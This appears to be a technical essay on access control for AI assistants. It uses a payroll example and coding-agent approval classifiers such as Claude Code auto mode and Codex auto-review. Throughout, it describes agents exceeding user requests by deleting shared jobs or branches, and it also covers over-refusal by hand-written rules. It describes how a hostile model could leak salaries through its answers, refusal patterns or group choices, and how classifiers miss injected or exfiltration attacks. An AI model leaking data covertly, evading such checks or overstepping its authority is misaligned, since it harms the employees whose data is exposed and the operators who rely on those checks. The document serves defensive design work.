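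Štorek and colleagues proved that GIF does not underestimate the information carried by very small changes around the actual input, provided that the model responds smoothly. The guarantee does not extend to larger changes, such as the differences between salaries. Suppose a hostile model uses its opening words to signal whether Ravi earns at least 64,000. If he earns 50,000, a small change to that figure would not alter the opening words, so GIF could measure almost no flow even though the words reveal that he earns less than 64,000. GIF is therefore better at finding what influenced an ordinary model than at containing a hostile one.

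### Release by fixed code

The simplest trusted part for Anna's question is a short program that compares her salary with the median for her group and releases only "below", "close" or "above". People can analyse such a program completely, and the language model never has to read the salaries.

The model can still do the part of the task that needs judgement. It could read the job descriptions, which all staff may see, and propose groups of comparable jobs. Since it has read no salaries, it cannot leak them through its choice of groups. But a hostile model could put Anna in a group with only Priya, so that the comparison revealed whether Priya earned more. The program should therefore require a minimum group size. It should also use the same groups for everyone, so that nobody can work out a salary by comparing two slightly different groups.

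APPA supports this kind of release by letting the operator register a program as a trusted transformation and specify which labels it may accept and produce. For exceptions, a person, a rule or another model can approve one exact action within limits set in advance. The approval does not loosen the session's label, so the model cannot reuse the approval to send something else.

Fixed code can handle only the questions its programmer anticipated. If Anna asks why she earns less than her colleagues, the answer may depend on their experience, appraisals and past roles, and no short formula can determine which of those facts she may learn.

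### Release by a model

A model could make that judgement, but it should be a different model from the one talking to the requester. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence whose prompt told an agent to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing private information. Earlier attacks had extracted 1.9 to 3.0 per cent of the protected items, but three new ones that disguised or split up the request extracted 43.8 to 75.6 per cent. In one of the new attacks, the agent helped to tidy a list of true and false records, and the entries it declined to delete showed which were true.

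The FlowSeal defence labels records by where they came from and checks every attempt to write or share something. When a release needs judgement, a separate model call compares the protected records with the proposed output. This call does not include the conversation, and the agent cannot skip it.

FlowSeal reduced leaks to between 0 and 3.3 per cent of protected items across eight attacks. Agents using it completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate from the list-tidying attack was 34.7 per cent under another defence and zero under FlowSeal.

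However, Shim and colleagues assumed that the agent was honest and did not test prompt injection. A hostile agent could encode a salary in a form the judge does not recognise. The requester may also influence the proposed output, which the judge reads. The judge is therefore part of the TCB for these releases, and its errors matter more if a requester can try again.

Štorek and colleagues use GIF to make such a judge cheaper by giving it the passages that most influenced an output. Given these passages, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, matched or exceeded the F1 score of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, at less than one eighty-first of the cost. The operator still relies on a model's judgement, and the judge may never see a passage whose influence GIF underestimates.

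### A trusted intermediary with restricted answers

In 2025, Ilia Shumailov and co-authors proposed using a capable model as a trusted intermediary with restricted outputs. To answer Anna's question, the model would read her colleagues' salaries, appraisals and work histories, then say only whether the company's pay rules explained the difference. The company would rely on the model to judge correctly, but the restricted outputs would limit what a hostile model could leak.

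The limit follows from the number of possible answers. Let S be the secret data and A an answer with k possible values. The information that A carries about S is

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ k,

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees it, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the secret. For a yes-or-no answer, k is 2, so the limit is one bit. If the system can also report an error, k is 3 and the limit rises to about 1.6 bits. The time taken to answer can carry more, so the system should reply after a fixed delay.

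A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average, but a particular answer can reveal much more. Suppose Priya's salary is equally likely to be any of 50,000 amounts, and someone asks whether she earns exactly 64,217. A "yes" reveals her salary completely, but the chance of getting one is only 1 in 50,000. Averaged over both possible answers, a yes-or-no question can at most double the chance of guessing her salary, from 1 in 50,000 to 2 in 50,000.

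A series of n answers, each with k possible values, has at most kⁿ possible outcomes and can carry up to n log₂ k bits. Limiting each employee to one question would not be enough, because 17 employees could each ask one about Priya's salary and combine the answers. The company therefore has to count the answers given about each salary, not only those given to each requester.

Suppose a company allows three yes-or-no answers a year about any salary. Three answers have eight possible outcomes, enough to narrow a salary known to be between 40,000 and 80,000 to a band of 5,000. A question about a group of 12 employees counts toward the limit for all 12 salaries, so after three such questions the company would have to refuse everyone else in the group until the following year. It could instead use all three answers at once by having fixed code publish which of the eight bands contains the group's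 median salary. All 12 employees could then compare their own pay with that band, and rereading it would reveal nothing more.

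## Can the model have a limited say in access decisions?

An operator can use a model's judgement without relying on it to protect data. Fixed rules limit what a requester may do, and the model can refuse requests the rules allow but can't grant ones they forbid. This deny-only check can still block legitimate requests. Some similar-looking products also let the model approve actions, which makes it a trusted component.

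### Rules that depend on meaning

Suppose a payroll officer asks the assistant to correct Priya's tax code. The officer is allowed to change any tax code and any bank account, so the database would also accept a change to Ravi's bank account in the same session. The company wants the assistant to do only what the task needs, but roles and attributes can't express this limit, because the officer's role and Ravi's record are the same whatever she asked for. Something has to read her request and compare it with the action the assistant is attempting.

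Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar examples from coding agents. When one user said "cancel my job", the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer. A permission check will allow such a deletion if the user's account permits it.

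### People who approve everything

The company could ask the officer to confirm each action, since she knows what she meant. But people stop reading requests when they see too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. They seem to pay more attention to occasional large decisions than to frequent small ones.

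Most approval prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these requests overall, about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89 per cent.

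Anthropic sells the model-based reviewer, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But real users also avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### Three ways to combine the verdicts

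Let R be the set of requests that the fixed rules allow, and M the set that the model allows. The operator can combine them in three ways:

| Who decides | Requests allowed | If a hostile model allows everything | If it refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | M | Everything | Nothing |
| Either may allow | R ∪ M | Everything | R |
| Both must allow | R ∩ M | R | Nothing |

Models that decide alone make too many errors to replace rules that code can enforce. If either the model or the rules can allow a request, the model can help people whose legitimate requests the rules didn't foresee, but every request it approves by mistake gives access that no rule granted.

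When both must allow, the model can't widen access. Any request in R ∩ M is in R, by the definition of an intersection, so

R ∩ M ⊆ R.

This holds whatever M contains, even if a requester has complete control of the model. An attacker who deceives the model gets no more access than the rules alone would allow. The model is therefore outside the trusted computing base (TCB) for the rules in R.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* applies the same principle to policies in general. Wu and colleagues describe a root policy and an operational policy. The operational policy may add conditions to the root policy but may not remove or weaken any. An action must meet every condition in both, and missing, expired or conflicting evidence does not meet a condition. The payroll company could put its fixed rules in the root policy and add the model's approval as another condition in the operational policy.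 The approval must cover the exact action that runs. Otherwise, the assistant could get approval to change Priya's tax code and then change Ravi's bank account.

Anthropic's experiment shows how much the choice matters when a person takes the place of the fixed rules. The model blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the model allowed. Both blocked another 137. These figures give the following results:

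| Who decides | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| The model alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either may allow | 137 (13.0%) |
| Both must allow | 943 (89.6%) |

Requiring approval from both the model and the person would have stopped the most commands, but only six more than the model alone, and the person would still have had to answer every prompt.

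### What a deny-only model can still do

A deny-only model can still refuse legitimate requests. Suppose the rules allow 50,000 legitimate requests a month and 50 that are misuse. If the model refuses 2 per cent of the legitimate requests and stops 45 of the misuses, it makes 1,000 wrong refusals, or about 22 for each misuse it prevents. If a help desk can override refusals, its staff will find that nearly all of them are mistakes, and may start approving overrides without reading the requests.

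A hostile model could also choose whom to refuse. If an attacker has redirected Priya's salary, the model could block her attempts to correct the account number.

The proof assumes that R stays the same whatever the model does. When a manager leaves, an administrator has to remove his permissions. If the model refuses that change, the manager keeps his access. The company should therefore not let the model refuse requests that only remove access. It should also not automatically send refused requests to someone who can override the fixed rules, because a refusal could then lead to access outside R.

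The operator can also undermine the rule by loosening R because the model is there. Suppose the company lets managers read every salary and relies on the model to refuse lookups that a manager's task doesn't need. The model still can't exceed the written rules, but the company now depends on it to protect most salaries. To keep the model outside the TCB, the company has to set R as if there were no model.

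Refusals can also carry information. If the checking model reads every payroll record, a hostile model could reveal Priya's salary through its pattern of approvals and refusals. If the model writes a reason for each refusal, a single reason could contain the whole figure. The company can prevent both leaks by giving the checking model only information that the requester may see.

### How much power designers give the model

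Designers disagree about how much a model should decide. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer between an agent and the models, tools and stored memory it uses. The agent has a permission only if its developer declared it, the operator granted it and the current context allows it.

Fixed rules check each action before it runs. When the rules aren't enough to decide on an ambiguous or high-impact action, a language model judges whether it fits the user's goal. Another model screens incoming content for attempts to manipulate the agent. The operating system limits which files and network addresses each tool can reach.

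Zou and colleagues place both models inside the TCB because the models' decisions affect what the agent reads and what it may do. They call reducing this reliance a priority and ask whether the fixed rules and operating-system limits could replace the model that judges actions. However, their formal list of the TCB's parts omits both models, so it understates what the design relies on. Sharma and Shah put such classifiers outside the TCB, even where a policy depends on their output.

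The model that judges actions is more than a deny-only check if its approval settles cases the rules left open. A hostile model could then approve every such case, up to the agent's maximum permissions. The content screen matters less for limiting actions, because the rest of the design already assumes that the agent may be hostile. Zou and colleagues have not yet tested the design thoroughly for speed or resistance to attack.

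*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) gives the model less power. Before an agent can act, it needs permission for the resource, approval from a fixed policy or a person, and enough remaining budget. The action must also stay within any limits set for the task. All conditions must hold, so a person's approval can't replace a missing permission.

A classifier, off by default, can examine requests awaiting approval. It outputs findings and its confidence in them, with no field for "allow" or "deny". A finding can stop an automatic approval or send the request to a person, but it can't issue a final refusal, change a label or supply a missing permission. Automatic approval covers only a fixed list of low-risk operations, such as reading files and comparing versions, and each approval works once.

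A mistaken finding therefore takes up a person's time but doesn't block the request. If mistakes are common, however, people will again have too many prompts to read. A hostile classifier can also have some influence over access by reporting nothing, since a listed operation may then run without a person seeing it. The operator limits this risk by listing only a few harmless operations.

Zhang's main evaluation recorded no unauthorised effects and no wrong refusals, each out of 119. Even for a random sample, zero out of 119 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5 per cent. The results are for the whole system and do not measure the classifier's accuracy.

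### Errors in hand-written rules

An operator can also reverse the roles, so that a learned model grants access and fixed rules can only refuse it. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) examined this arrangement in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*. If M is the set of requests the model grants and H is the set the fixed rules always refuse, the system allows M ∖ H, the requests in M that are not in H. A hostile model can grant any request outside H, so the operator has to trust the model to refuse every request that should be forbidden but is missing from H.

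The test used E-Document and Workforce, two public policies based on real case studies. The learned model was a set of decision trees, not a language model, and its training examples contained deliberate errors. On its own, the model would have allowed 41 per cent of the requests in H for E-Document and 21 per cent for Workforce. The fixed rules blocked all of these. But H covered only 4.2 per cent of possible requests for E-Document and 15.7 per cent for Workforce. Even with correct rules in place, the Workforce system still allowed 16.4 per cent of forbidden requests.

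Those rules were correct because Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati had checked them and removed the faulty ones. They began with policies that had both a plain-language description and a formal version. One of the researchers and three language models each read only the descriptions and wrote rules for what the system should always refuse. A program then checked every rule against every request that the formal policy allowed, and a rule failed if it refused any of them.

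The table's second column counts only rules based on sentences that explicitly stated a restriction. The other columns show what would have happened if the operator had used all of a writer's rules without checking them:

| Who wrote the rules | Rules that failed | Permitted E-Document requests refused | Permitted Workforce requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the researchers | 16 of 23 | 52% | 55% |
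| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 16% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 27% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70% | 78% |

Most failures happened when a restriction meant for one section of the policy description became a rule that applied everywhere. In E-Document, for example, one sentence allows only the sales department to send, view or search invoices. A rule based on that sentence refuses everyone else, including auditors, but another part of the policy lets auditors read invoices. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati traced 137,454 wrongly refused requests and found that some other part of the policy permitted 97 per cent of them.

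These mistakes look like caution, so an operator who measures only improper access can easily miss them. On E-Document, the researcher's unchecked rules reduced the share of forbidden requests that the system allowed from 30 to 8 per cent, but they also blocked 54 per cent of the requests it should have granted.

Twelve of the 113 rules that the language models wrote had no effect because they covered no possible request. For example, one sentence restricted "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. Such a rule never refuses anyone, so it passes the test for wrong refusals. The operator also has to check that each rule covers at least one request.

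Checking every request matters because if a rule wrongly refuses 400 of 600,000 requests, a random test of 1,000 has about a 51 per cent chance of missing the fault. The program checked 55 rules across five policies in about a tenth of a second.

However, the check needs a complete formal record of what the policy allows, and an operator who has one can enforce it with ordinary code instead of having a learned model decide. Without a complete record, the operator can check the rules only against the part that somebody has written down. Only E-Document and Workforce contained explicit restrictions, so the failure rates may not apply to other policies.

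### Models that draft rules and labels

The language models in this audit wrote rules that code would later enforce. An operator who uses any model this way relies on whoever reviews the drafts.

The effect of a bad drafted rule depends on whether it grants or refuses access. Suppose the existing rules allow a set of requests R. If a drafted rule refuses the requests in D, the system allows R ∖ D, so the rule can't add access. The reviewer then mainly has to look for wrong refusals, which could be numerous. If a drafted rule grants the requests in A, the system allows R ∪ A, and the reviewer has to catch anything in A that the policy should forbid.

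Having a program list every request whose outcome would change is a better way to find errors caused by interactions between rules than reading a draft one rule at a time. If a draft says, "Team leaders may read appraisals for their projects," the program could show that this gives 40 people access to 600 appraisals, including the finance director's because he sponsors a project. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati point to existing tools for such comparisons, including Margrave, which analyses the effect of policy changes, and Zelkova, which compares how permissive Amazon's cloud policies are. The reviewer still has to decide whether each change is right.

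Labels are harder to review, because no program can determine from a formal policy whether a document is sensitive. Suppose a model labels 10,000 old documents and a reviewer checks 500 at random. If a hostile model marks only the bonus file "all staff", the reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. The company can instead start from each file's existing permissions and let the model only tighten them. A hostile model could then hide files from people who need them, but could not expose any. Similarly, the classifier in Agent libOS can't change labels, and lowering an object's sensitivity requires a separate administrative permission.

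### Coding agents that let a model approve actions

In both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a model can replace the person who approves actions. Anthropic explains how Claude Code's auto mode works:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and actions that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode ignores advance approvals that it recognises as broad enough to let the agent run any code.
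2. The agent may edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect those changes later.
3. A classifier based on a language model judges everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. A fast first pass errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower second pass reconsiders.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If no user is present, it stops.

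The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. Instructions planted in a web page therefore don't reach the classifier directly, although an agent that follows them still chooses the actions the classifier reviews. But without the tool results, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job number in a search or invented it.

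Anthropic published these error rates when the classifier used Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most wrong refusals but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the 17 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The classifier's role was to judge what users meant, and most of the misses Anthropic examined were failures of that judgement. It identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite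 the shared version history. Anthropic tried to correct this through the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, the classifier would wrongly block 200 of 50,000 permitted requests. In coding, a wrongly blocked request is often a minor nuisance, because the agent can usually find another method. But an employee who asks the payroll assistant for her own payslip may have no alternative.

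Anthropic reported further tests in August 2026. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks ten times each, using planted text. None succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded without auto mode, so the test gives little evidence of how much the classifier helped.

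The same test gives clearer evidence that a reviewer can help in OpenAI's Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83 per cent when another model reviewed its actions. OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises, second-hand, a stress test in which auto mode did much worse. Auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The test used an older model and deliberately varied tasks. Without the original study, the summary is weak evidence of the true failure rate, but it suggests that results depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose.

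OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to do something outside it. With Auto-review on, a separate agent answers these requests in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The feature doesn't enable network access or add folders that Codex may change freely. OpenAI separates the two agents because the agent doing the task is under pressure to treat the approval as an obstacle.

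A model that replaces the human reviewer can approve actions, unlike one added as a deny-only check. Let F be the actions that need no approval, Q those that do, P those that a person would approve, and M those that the model would approve. With a person as reviewer, the system allows F ∪ (Q ∩ P). With a model as reviewer, it allows F ∪ (Q ∩ M), which includes any action in Q that the model approves and the person would have refused. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them. The model is therefore a trusted component for any rule that depends on these approvals, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a tired person.

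Auto mode also has a category called "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to outside services. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve these actions, but it can block only those it recognises. An operator who needs a guarantee should block the destination at the network level or use a permission rule that runs before the classifier.

Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps a week later.

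The payroll company could not copy this arrangement unchanged, because Claude Code allows file reads without review and the company's policy is largely about who may read what. The database should therefore enforce the requester's rights on every read. For changes, the company could use a deny-only model to compare each new bank account with what the officer asked for. If the model finds a mismatch, the assistant could show the officer the old and new account numbers and ask her to confirm. She would see this question only occasionally, so she would be more likely to read it.
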